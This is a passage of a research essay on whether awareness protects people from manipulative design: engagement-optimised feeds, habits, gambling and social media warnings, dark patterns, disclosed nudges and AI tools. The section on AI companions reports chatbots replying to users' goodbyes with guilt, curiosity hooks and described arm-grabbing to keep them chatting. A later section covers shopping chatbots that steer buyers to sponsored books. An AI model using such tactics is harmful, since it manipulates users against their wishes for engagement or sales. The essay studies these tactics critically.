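Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, the user would like to stop but continues until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes p/(1 − p) more posts on average. Those posts have no value to the reflective self and each costs W in lost time. So:

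average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value of a visit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the feed.

Suppose v is 1.3, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The user wants ten posts on average and gains 0.3 from each, for a total of 3.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 posts | 3 |
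| 0.5 | 11 posts | 2 |
| 0.75 | 13 posts | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 posts (would be 14) | 0 (would be −1) |

Each post that moreishness adds to the session lowers the user's net value by 1. A platform that adjusted p to make sessions as long as possible would choose 0.75, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Above 0.75, the user would suddenly quit after a period of rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the user's net value is zero at maximum engagement.

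The platform in this model may want to make users happy but be unable to see their net value, so it uses session length as a guide. Session length is ambiguous, though. If the platform improved its posts so that q rose from 0.9 to about 0.923, with no moreishness, sessions would also average 13 posts, but the user's net value would be 3.9 instead of 0.

Moreish posts can also be better posts. If v rises with moreishness, as 1.3 + 0.4p, the user's net value rises from 3 to a peak of 4 when p is 0.5, then falls to zero when p is about 0.87. Sessions are longest at that same point, at about 16.5 posts, so some moreishness is good for this user, but maximising engagement removes the whole benefit.

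### Where awareness can act

The reflective self decides whether to open the feed. During the session, it decides whether to continue only when a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them, so their users already have the most useful kind of awareness, that of the feed's effect on themselves. Yet when p is 0.5, these users view on average one more post than they want. They know this will happen and open the feed because the visit is worthwhile anyway.

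Real users may be less well informed. Suppose someone believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.8. They expect a net value of 2, open the feed and lose 1 on average. If they learned the true figure, they would stay away, but learning it would not shorten a session they had already started. Awareness therefore protects users in the model from feeds that leave them worse off overall, but it does not stop a platform from taking nearly all of the benefit they could have had.

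This conclusion depends on the assumption that the impulsive self always wins when a post appeals to it. People sometimes put down their phones midway through an entertaining video, which the model cannot represent. The model also gives no weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment, which some users might reasonably want to count. It is still valuable because it shows that knowledge that helps before a session can be useless once the session has started.

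### Engagement and stated preferences

Some field evidence suggests that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. But these experiments tested staying off whole platforms, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their own engagement-ranked timelines and about posts they would have seen in chronological order. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

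The model predicts this kind of gap, but the study did not test whether impulsive scrolling caused it. People may click on an infuriating post because they think it is important, or tell researchers they dislike it to make a better impression. The study also covers one platform at one time, and its clearest evidence of a mismatch concerns political posts.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it could also reinforce echo chambers. Such a ranking would rely less on users' self-control, because their considered judgement would affect the feed before they started scrolling.

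## Habit and repeated use

Someone who has opened the same app every day for a year may open it again out of habit, without deciding to. Psychologists define a habit as a learned link between a cue and a response. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) explains that people form a habit by repeating a rewarding response in the same setting. Eventually the setting alone brings the response to mind, and they respond with little regard for the outcome. For an app, the cue might be a badge on its icon or a dull moment at work. The habit can persist after the person no longer wants whatever made the app rewarding.

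This is a problem for warnings, which mostly change what people know or want. A warning may teach people about a risk, and even make them intend to cut down, without getting them to use the product less.

### How repetition builds a habit

A simple learning rule shows why. Let H be the strength of a habit, from 0 (the cue has no effect) to 1 (the cue always triggers the response). Each repetition closes a fixed fraction r of the gap between H and 1:

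new H = H + r(1 − H)

Starting from zero, the strength after n repetitions is:

H = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If r is 0.05, the first repetition raises H to 0.05 and the second to 0.0975. After 30 repetitions, H is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 0.79.

Nothing in this rule depends on what the person wants. Information may change their goal, but H stays where it was. Suppose that H is also the chance that habit decides what the person does when the cue appears, and that otherwise they act on their goal. If g is the chance that they would open the app when acting on their goal, then:

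chance of opening the app = H + (1 − H)g

Now suppose a very convincing warning lowers g from 80% to 20%.

| Repetitions before the warning | Habit strength (H) | Chance of opening before the warning | Chance of opening after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 0.79 | 96% | 83% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 99% | 96% |

The warning changes everyone's goal by 60 percentage points, but after 30 repetitions it changes behaviour by only 13. A survey of intentions would therefore greatly overstate its effect on behaviour.

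The model is too pessimistic in some respects. It leaves out forgetting and the possibility that people stop themselves just before tapping the icon. People can also remove the cue, for instance by turning off notifications, and a warning might prompt them to do that.

### Foreseeing a habit without stopping it

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied habits on people's own phones. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day at the start of the study.

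They offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less during one three-week period. The bonus paid $50 for each hour that their average daily use fell below a benchmark based on their earlier use, up to $150. People learned about it three weeks before the period began.

| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Before the bonus began | −5 minutes |
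| While it was available | −56 minutes |
| Just after it ended | −19 minutes |
| The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

Without any payment, about a third of the reduction remained at first, and about a fifth remained in the last period. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. The term covers more than a link between a cue and a response, since people might also develop a taste for the apps, and the experiment can't separate the two.

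Participants predicted all this well. On average, they expected the bonus to cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and they correctly expected some of the reduction to last. People who acted on this knowledge would have cut down in advance to make the paid weeks easier. The 5-minute reduction before the bonus was only 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Even that may not have been preparation, because most of it came in the first half of the period before the bonus.

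In a separate randomisation, 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. When they reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. Some could get more time immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not override the limit that day. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits tight enough to restrict their usual use, although nobody paid them to set limits. But about half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

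Allcott and colleagues interpret the demand for limits as a sign that people knew they had a self-control problem. In their model, people act as if each minute of use were worth γ more than they judged it to be when planning the day before. A fully naive person expects γ to be zero, and a fully sophisticated person predicts it correctly. The participants were much closer to sophisticated. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

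Their estimate of the total effect of self-control problems is larger than 22 minutes, because giving in to temptation also strengthens the habit. If each extra minute of regular daily use eventually creates k more, the total is:

22 × (1 + k + k² + …) = 22/(1 − k)

The full model gives a total of 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use, which corresponds to a k of about 0.54. This figure depends on assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so offering the feature alone would probably have a smaller effect.

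People can evidently foresee a habit quite accurately and still continue it. But their awareness was still useful, because it is probably why so many of them accepted a tool that would restrain them later.

### Habitual sharing and accuracy reminders

Habits might also help explain why people share false news. In the second of Ceylan and colleagues' four studies, 839 Facebook users said whether they would share each of 16 headlines, half true and half false. Half the participants first judged whether each headline was accurate. They then shared 9% of the false headlines, compared with 13% among people who made their sharing decisions first. The two groups shared true headlines at nearly the same rate.

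Ceylan and colleagues measured habit strength by asking people to what extent they shared news automatically or without thinking. The 15% with the strongest habits were responsible for 39% of the false headlines shared. The researchers concluded that drawing attention to accuracy was useful, but "not among the most habitual users".

That conclusion doesn't follow from their data. In Transparent Replications' *Report #12*, Handley-Miner and Metskas point out that it rests on not finding a difference in the reminder's effect between people with stronger and weaker habits. A reminder that helped everyone equally would produce the same result, and the coefficients they reproduce are close to that pattern. Judging accuracy first lowered the odds of sharing a false headline by about 39%, and the estimate barely changed with habit strength.

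They also found that one of the four habit questions mistakenly asked about reading news instead of sharing it, and that the study was probably too small to detect the difference it was designed to test. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of these problems are. Even allowing for these problems, people who reported stronger habits shared more false headlines, and a reminder may well have helped them too. However, participants made these choices in a survey, without the cues and rewards of their own Facebook feeds.

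Ceylan and colleagues' fourth study is better evidence that people's behaviour can change without a change in their goals. Its 601 participants first chose whether to share each of 80 headlines. One group received points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, another received points for the reverse, and a third received none. Everyone then made 16 more choices without points.

| Earlier training | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
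|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| No points | 40% | 24% |
| Points for misinformation | 54% | 33% |

All three groups said afterwards that sharing accurate information was very important to them, with averages between 6.46 and 6.64 out of 7. Yet those who had earned points for spreading misinformation still shared more of it than the others. The accuracy training increased only the sharing of true headlines, and its group shared just as many false ones as the group with no points. The final choices came straight after the training, so the study can't show that anyone had formed a lasting habit.

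### What gambling messages change

Researchers have tested warnings on gamblers for much longer than on users of social media. British betting adverts used to carry the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". In a randomised experiment reported in 2022, the psychologist Philip Newall and colleagues had people play online roulette for real money and found no sign that the slogan made them bet less. According to *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting*, gamblers largely ignore generic slogans on signs in venues, and some messages backfire when they reach the wrong audience. One gambler interviewed for *Frequent gamblers’ perceptions of the role of gambling marketing in their behaviour* complained that the slogan gave people no practical way to reduce their risk.

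Getting gamblers to notice a message is easier than getting them to change their behaviour. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students at gambling machines, in which 83% could recall a pop-up message without help but only 15.6% could recall a static one. In another experiment in the review, messages that corrected mistaken beliefs about gambling reduced those beliefs more than a break in play did. Neither the messages nor the breaks showed an overall effect on gambling behaviour, but with only 40 participants the researchers could easily have missed a small one.

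Teaching works well on one specific error that slot machine players make. Many machines let players bet on many lines at once, so a player might stake £1 on a spin and get 30p back while the machine flashes and plays a victory tune. The player has lost 70p, but many players remember such a spin, which researchers call a loss disguised as a win, as a win. In 2017 Candice Graydon, Mike Dixon and colleagues showed novice players a short animation explaining these losses. Their estimates of how often they had won were then more accurate than those of players who had seen an unrelated animation.

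The animation showed these players which spins were misleading and in which direction, and they could work out the size of the error by comparing the payout with the stake. People facing an anchor or a warm description usually lack this information. The animation corrected what the players knew about their results, but a player who knows exactly how much each spin costs may still want another spin.

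Some education has affected behaviour as well. *The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* describes an animated video about how slot machines work that strengthened people's intentions to stay within their limits and made them exceed those limits less often. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* reports that players were more likely to stick to a spending limit if a pop-up reminded them of it during play. It also cites experiments in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" affected players' thoughts and later behaviour more than plain information did. A player who has set a limit already has the right goal, and the pop-up reminds them of it while they can still act on it.

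### Warning labels on social media

In 2024 the US Surgeon General called for health warnings on social media, and several states have since required them. Stanford's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) describes a test by Anna Grummon and colleagues with 1,012 people aged 13 to 29. Each participant saw 15 messages in random order, laid out as if on Instagram. Thirteen were health warnings, one suggested taking a break, and one was a control message about seat belts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and raised their awareness of the harms.

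The health warnings and the break reminder scored an average of 0.32 to 0.62 higher than the control on discouragement, according to HealthDay's *Social media warnings could discourage use among teens, young adults* (2026). The control was advice about seat belts, which gives users no reason to close Instagram, so the break reminder, which resembles one that TikTok uses, is a harder test. Most of the health warnings scored 0.16 to 0.30 higher than the reminder, and those about mental health were the most discouraging. The exception was the warning about addiction, which scored only 0.07 higher.

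These ratings are evidence of what people know and, at most, what they intend to do. Grummon argues that well-designed labels on tobacco and alcohol change behaviour on average, but that social media pop-ups are different enough to need their own tests. Her team has not yet measured whether the warnings reduce use.

The available measurements of use come from break reminders and time-limit prompts, and they are less encouraging. TikTok tested a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use in a day. Kentucky alleges in its lawsuit against the company that the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, about 1.4%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes an internal document in which TikTok judged the tool by whether it was "improving public trust in the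 TikTok platform via media coverage". The documents became public through a complaint against TikTok, so they may be a one-sided selection.

Reminders may even increase use. University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) reports research by Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan on TikTok's break reminders and daily limits. Users who were less sceptical of advertising opened TikTok more often and stayed longer when it offered these tools. Newman suggests that the tools made the company seem more authentic to them. More sceptical users did not change their behaviour significantly. Persuasion knowledge may therefore have stopped the tools from increasing these users' time on TikTok, without helping them cut back.

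*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a field experiment that logged teenagers' phone use, likewise found no significant change in use from prompts to reflect when opening an app, though short waiting delays reduced use considerably. Unlike the more discouraging labels in Grummon's study, none of these messages warned people about depression or anxiety, so a health warning might do better.

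### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. People can say goodbye to a companion, unlike a feed, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when they do. Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

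The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. For each app, they used GPT-4o to play the user in 200 short conversations, sent a farewell at the end of each and recorded the reply. They coded 37.4% of replies across five of the apps as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so companion apps do not have to produce such replies.

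To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a neutral message or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. A button to end the conversation then appeared. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using such an app, read one of the replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

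| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

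The reply that kept people talking longest appealed to their curiosity, and it did not make them more inclined to leave the app for good. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they seem to have recognised the tactic without holding it against the app. The cruder replies also kept people talking, partly by making them angry, but they produced much stronger intentions to quit.

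People who stayed had not necessarily changed their minds about leaving. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply from the companion, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many replied out of politeness. One person said they might be back after eight that evening, even though the companion had just described grabbing them by the arm.

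In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The hook therefore doesn't depend on a long relationship, but the experiment provides little evidence about habit because participants were meeting the companion for the first time. De Freitas and colleagues also didn't test whether a warning would help. It might, because a user who knows about the hook could decide beforehand to close the app straight after saying goodbye.

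There is less evidence on repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked how much people liked an AI companion and how distressed they were at being separated from it. Over time, 23.0% came to want the companion more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because random fluctuation would put about a quarter of people in this group if the researchers classified them only by whether each measure rose or fell. The comparison between companions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a companion designed to seek a relationship instead of one designed to avoid it.

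*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a more reassuring result from an earlier experiment. People who used AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks reported growing attachment to it, but no measurable increase in dependency. Five weeks may be too short for dependency to develop, and people may not recognise it in themselves.

Some people do recognise the habit. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who called their use an addiction, deleted the app and then reinstalled it, sometimes many times. One wrote that they had deleted it "countless times" but always came back to it when feeling low. If low mood had become the cue for using the app, deleting the app would not have removed that cue. The posts come from teenagers worried enough to write about their use, so they can't show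 how common this cycle is, or how many others noticed a problem and stopped.

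## Manipulative interface design and disclosed defaults

An AI companion can delay someone who wants to leave, but the button that ends the chat still works. Some websites hide the exit button or put several screens in front of it. Researchers and regulators call such designs dark patterns, meaning interface or conversational designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Some dark patterns hide something from the user. Others are in plain view but make refusing slow, tiring or awkward, and awareness helps much less against these.

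### Preselection, obstruction and false urgency

In preselection, the user reaches a checkout page and finds the box next to "add two years' insurance" already ticked. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, list several reasons why people keep such defaults. Changing a default takes effort, and people may read the default as a recommendation or as what most customers choose. It can also become a reference point, so removing the insurance feels like a loss.

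A shopper who doesn't want insurance can untick a pre-ticked box with one click, so they mainly need to notice it. But a default can also affect how much people value something. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked consumers to put a price on their Facebook data. People valued it 14–22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. They may notice the default and still not know that it has changed their price.

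Obstruction adds work to the choices a company doesn't want users to make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of how AI agents and people cope with manipulative websites, included a subscription that users could cancel only by clicking through several confirmation screens, choosing a reason and entering their password. This works because people tend to put off a small hassle today even when it would save them money for months. Users can see every step but still have to complete them all to cancel. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had deceptively enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription and deliberately made it complicated to cancel. According to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*, the case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, including $1.5 billion in refunds.

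False urgency is an untrue message such as "only 2 left" or a meaningless countdown. It uses people's fear of missing out to hurry them into buying before they might compare prices. Shoppers can easily see the message but can't tell whether it is true. Someone who knows the tactic can treat the message as weak evidence, but stock does sometimes run out. A shopper who thinks one in four such messages is true, and who would lose a £20 discount if this one were, risks £5 on average by waiting. The shopper could rule out that loss only by knowing that this particular message is false.

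### Hidden choices and costly choices

A calculation shows why it matters whether a shop hides a paid extra or makes it laborious to refuse. Suppose 80% of customers who saw the extra would refuse it if that took one click, but only 30% would if it took five minutes. If the shop hides the extra and a quarter of customers notice it, 20% refuse, assuming those who notice are typical. A warning that points it out to everyone raises that to 80%. If refusing takes five minutes, only 30% refuse even when everyone has seen the extra.

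| Design of the extra | Refuse without the warning | Refuse with the warning | Share of the influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, one click to refuse | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Visible, five minutes to refuse | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Hidden, five minutes to refuse | 7.5% | 30% | 31% |

In the last row, the warning quadruples refusals but reduces the effect only from 72.5 to 50 percentage points.

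The warning in this example is unusually good because it identifies exactly what the shop has hidden. General knowledge of the tactic helps less. In another test from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a clause about data sharing sat deep inside a scrolling box of terms. To avoid agreeing to it, a user had to find the clause and abandon the task. General awareness might lead someone to suspect a hidden clause, but they would still have to read all the terms to find it. In a further test, the notice that subscribing meant sharing personal data appeared directly above the button. Users who read it understood the terms, but they could refuse only by going without the subscription.

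Knowledge can help users against designs that make an action difficult if they have it early enough. Someone who has heard that a subscription is hard to cancel can decline the free trial. After they have signed up, the same knowledge mostly just prepares them for a tedious cancellation process.

### How much dark patterns change choices

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured the effect by offering Americans a fictitious identity-theft protection service. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and explained everything afterwards. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, including a preselected, "recommended" option to accept and a decline option that required them to say they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw more aggressive patterns. Those who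 kept declining had to sit through screens of information about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded final question.

| Design | Accepted the service |
|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. People evidently noticed the pressure and resented it, yet far more of them signed up. For a company that wants to keep its customers, the mild version may be the better choice, much like the curiosity hook in companion apps. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild patterns. When dark patterns were used, the price of the service had no detectable effect on how many people accepted it.

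A second experiment tested individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the most effective, while messages urging people to act at once did not increase sales. This fits the idea that visible pressure is easier to resist than a concealed fact or a tedious procedure. People may also have become used to such messages. Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues cite research suggesting that travel websites have used scarcity messages so much that people now ignore them on other sites too.

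Neither experiment tested a defence, but Strahilevitz and three colleagues later did, using a mock video-streaming service with real film titles and artwork. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, more than 1,700 people signed up to test the service and made six privacy choices along the way. The researchers told half to choose the most private settings throughout, and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some participants saw dark patterns, such as repeated requests to reconsider or extra clicks to choose the private option.

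Having a privacy goal protected people somewhat, but several of the patterns still led them to give up data. The patterns affected people of all ages, incomes and education levels, so the earlier finding about education seems less general. When people could see an option to stop the company selling their data, a large majority used it, and a substantial minority managed to do so despite the dark patterns.

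The experiment tested motivation, although the paper presents the result as evidence that awareness is not enough. The privacy group knew what they wanted, but nobody had told them that the interface was designed to trick them, or how. In terms of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correction, they had a reason to correct but did not necessarily know about the bias. A group told about the tactics might have done better, at least against the ones that worked by hiding something.

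### Recognising a pattern and resisting it

*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 406 people in the UK to measure their general awareness of manipulative design and their ability to recognise particular dark patterns. Participants first rated statements about, for example, whether website design can influence their own choices. They then saw ten interfaces for 10 to 40 seconds each, nine of which contained dark patterns, and described anything that might influence them. Finally, the researchers explained the patterns, and participants rated how likely each design was to influence them and how acceptable it was.

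Most people (59%) correctly identified the patterns in at least five of the nine interfaces. Success varied greatly between patterns, as these six show. The ratings run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Dark pattern | Fully recognised it | "Likely to influence me" | "Acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-demand or limited-time message | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Shaming users who decline | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
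| Autoplay | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Preselection with a trick question | 40% | −0.14 | −0.73 |
| Hidden information with a trick question | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |
| Bundled or forced consent | 14% | 0.36 | −0.64 |

General awareness made no consistent difference to how much influence people reported, except that people who strongly agreed that design can influence them also expected the tested designs to do so. This may just mean that they answered two similar questions consistently. One participant who claimed to know most manipulative practices named video streaming and booking accommodation as areas "where I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it".

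People who recognised more of the specific patterns reported less influence. Each extra pattern recognised was associated with a total influence rating about 0.58 points lower, on a scale from −18 to 18. The predicted gap between someone who recognised all nine patterns and someone who recognised none is about 5 points on this 36-point range.

In its summary, IRiSC Lab, the researchers' own group, says that people who recognise dark patterns more easily "are less likely to be influenced". The survey can't support that, because nobody in it bought, declined or cancelled anything. It measured how susceptible people thought they were, and people are poor judges of this. The same participants were much more worried about other people being manipulated (0.60) than about themselves (−0.29). Someone who has just spotted seven of nine patterns has good reason to feel hard to fool, whether or not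 they would untick a pre-ticked box on a real website.

Even if people who are good at spotting manipulative designs are more resistant to them, the skill may not be the cause. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues adjusted for age, education and use of online services, but not for patience or a general distrust of companies, either of which could make a person both better at noticing tricks and slower to click "accept". Participants also knew they were looking for something. To show that recognition protects people, researchers would have to teach it to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' choices.

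The table also gives a reason not to assume that people resist an influence when they recognise it. Urgency messages were the easiest to recognise, yet people rated these messages among the most likely to influence them. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, similar messages had no detectable effect on purchases. The settings differed, so both results could be right, but the contrast shows that people's impressions of an influence can be far from its measured effect.

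### When manipulation seems normal

People may also recognise a dark pattern and see nothing to resist. For *Resisting the “Matrix”*, Sánchez Chamorro (2025) interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 28 in Spain whom a charity had identified as at risk of social exclusion. Most were migrants. The participants tried to book a flight on Ryanair's website and buy something from the clothing retailer Shein, then discussed their experiences and examples of manipulative designs.

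The participants knew that websites were designed to steer them. One said that companies "play with your mind, and you fall". But they regarded this as ordinary marketing, and some found it useful to know that an item was running out. They clicked "accept" on cookie banners to get to the page. When a trick worked on them, many blamed users for not reading enough or not being informed.

Sánchez Chamorro could compare some of what people said with what they did. One woman accepted every cookie banner during the session, then said that she usually refused cookies but trusted these sites. In the booking task, some participants picked a highlighted option because they thought it was cheap, and none of them realised that it was the more expensive one. Most participants said that platforms did not influence them, but when asked directly, all of them admitted spending more time or money online than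 they intended.

Participants usually began to resist after something had gone wrong, such as paying for an unwanted subscription or falling for a scam. They then read more carefully, turned off notifications, asked a partner for help or stopped using the service. One pretended to be her own mother when she answered sales calls. People learned from losing money because the loss was easy to notice, whereas losing personal data had no visible consequence. A participant who closed a website when it asked for payment, for example, did nothing about the details she had already given it.

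The nineteen interviews suggest that knowing about a tactic may lead to resignation rather than the resistance that warnings are meant to encourage. They can't show how common such responses are or, without a comparison group, whether vulnerable people respond differently from others. The participants thought that more information would protect them, though many doubted they would understand it. Sánchez Chamorro cites conflicting studies on whether information helps. Explaining the design of a cookie banner reduced consent in one experiment but not in another.

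### Defaults that announce themselves

Governments use some of the same methods openly. A nudge tries to change behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without bans, significant restrictions or financial incentives. One example is making green electricity the standard tariff. In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges should be open enough for people to unmask them if they wish, but also that they "work best in the dark". If nudges do work best when hidden, disclosure should weaken them and so protect people from those they don't want.

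Bruns and colleagues pooled 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed nudges of the same kind. A disclosure might state that a default existed, what it was for or how it worked. The results are in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, and a positive figure means the disclosed nudge changed behaviour more.

The pooled effect of disclosure on behaviour was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23), so disclosure seems to have made nudges slightly more effective, if it changed anything. The effect is below the usual threshold for a small one, although Bruns and colleagues call it medium-sized. They found no reliable effect on what people thought of the nudge or whoever was behind it.

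The positive sign is doubtful. Two methods of correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects gave estimates of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third gave 0.40. The 14 preregistered behavioural tests averaged only 0.04. Some disclosures also asked people to help the researchers by going along with the default, and that request could easily have increased compliance.

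In the few studies that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated the average effect of a default at about d = 0.68. If disclosure lowered the effect by 0.09, the more pessimistic of the two corrected estimates, it would remove about 13% of the default's effect. At the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval (−0.27), it would remove about 40%. Most of the effect would remain in either case, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies.

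The evidence is also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, so the analysis provides little information about other kinds of nudge. Only two effects come from field studies, both about food, and they average 0.02. Nearly all the others come from laboratories or online panels, mostly with hypothetical choices or small stakes. People who keep a disclosed default on a 50p donation might well behave differently when choosing a mortgage.

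### Failed protection or willing acceptance

If disclosure doesn't weaken a default, this may be because disclosure fails to protect people. They may read that the default is meant to influence them but assume it mainly works on others. Or they may accept that it affects them but not bother to change it, since the notice doesn't make changing it any easier. In that case, the disclosed default resembles a very mild form of obstruction.

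Another explanation is that people don't want protection. The studies mostly tested defaults that promoted goals such as donations, environmental protection or health, and surveys find that most Europeans and Americans support nudges, especially open ones. Someone who learns that a default is meant to reduce carbon emissions may be glad to keep it. In that case the disclosure has worked, because it let them agree to an influence they would otherwise not have known about.

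Average behaviour can't show whether a notice has led people to accept a default's influence or has failed to protect them from it. Suppose 40% of people donate when there is no default, and 60% donate when donating is the default, whether or not a notice discloses it. If the extra 20% had no objection to donating and just hadn't got round to it, the notice has turned an unnoticed influence into an accepted one. If they wanted to keep their money, the notice has failed to protect them. A disclosure may also have two opposite effects that cancel out. Bruns and colleagues cite the suggestion that it gets people to think about the choice, which weakens inertia, while its wording can affect whether the default looks like a recommendation.

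The survey of dark patterns gives the second explanation some support. Participants rated autoplay as both the design most likely to influence them and the most acceptable, and those who found the designs more acceptable in general reported being influenced slightly more. Participants seem to have thought of autoplay as a convenience with a drawback. But people can also approve of a design out of habit or resignation, like the interviewees who accepted manipulation because they met it everywhere.

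Willing acceptance therefore plausibly explains the nudge studies, but it gives little reason to expect disclosed dark patterns to be harmless, because it depends on the user wanting roughly what the designer wants. In the streaming experiment, the privacy group had instructions that directly opposed the design, and the patterns still worked on many of them, although the patterns were not disclosed. To test whether disclosure protects people when interests conflict, researchers would need to record what people want, show them a disclosed default that goes against it, and compare their choices with those of people who saw an undisclosed default or no default.

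## Warnings in AI chat and AI-assisted writing

Chatbots and AI writing tools can influence people in ways that a pre-ticked box cannot. They can mix steering with real help, so a shopper can't avoid the steering without losing the recommendation. A chatbot can also adapt its steering with each reply. If the shopper mentions comfort, it can explain why the promoted headphones are the comfortable ones. Users contribute to this influence when they tell the chatbot what they care about or accept an AI tool's phrases into their own writing. They may later find it hard to tell their own reasons from the ones the software gave them.

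AI chats and AI-assisted writing sessions usually last minutes. People in the experiments on them had time to think, unlike the participants in Neely's word task, so a lack of time can't explain why a warning fails. They must instead be failing to notice the influence, failing to control it, or both.

### Labels on a persuasive shopping assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books it showed, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and people choosing without steering would pick one about 20% of the time.

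Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
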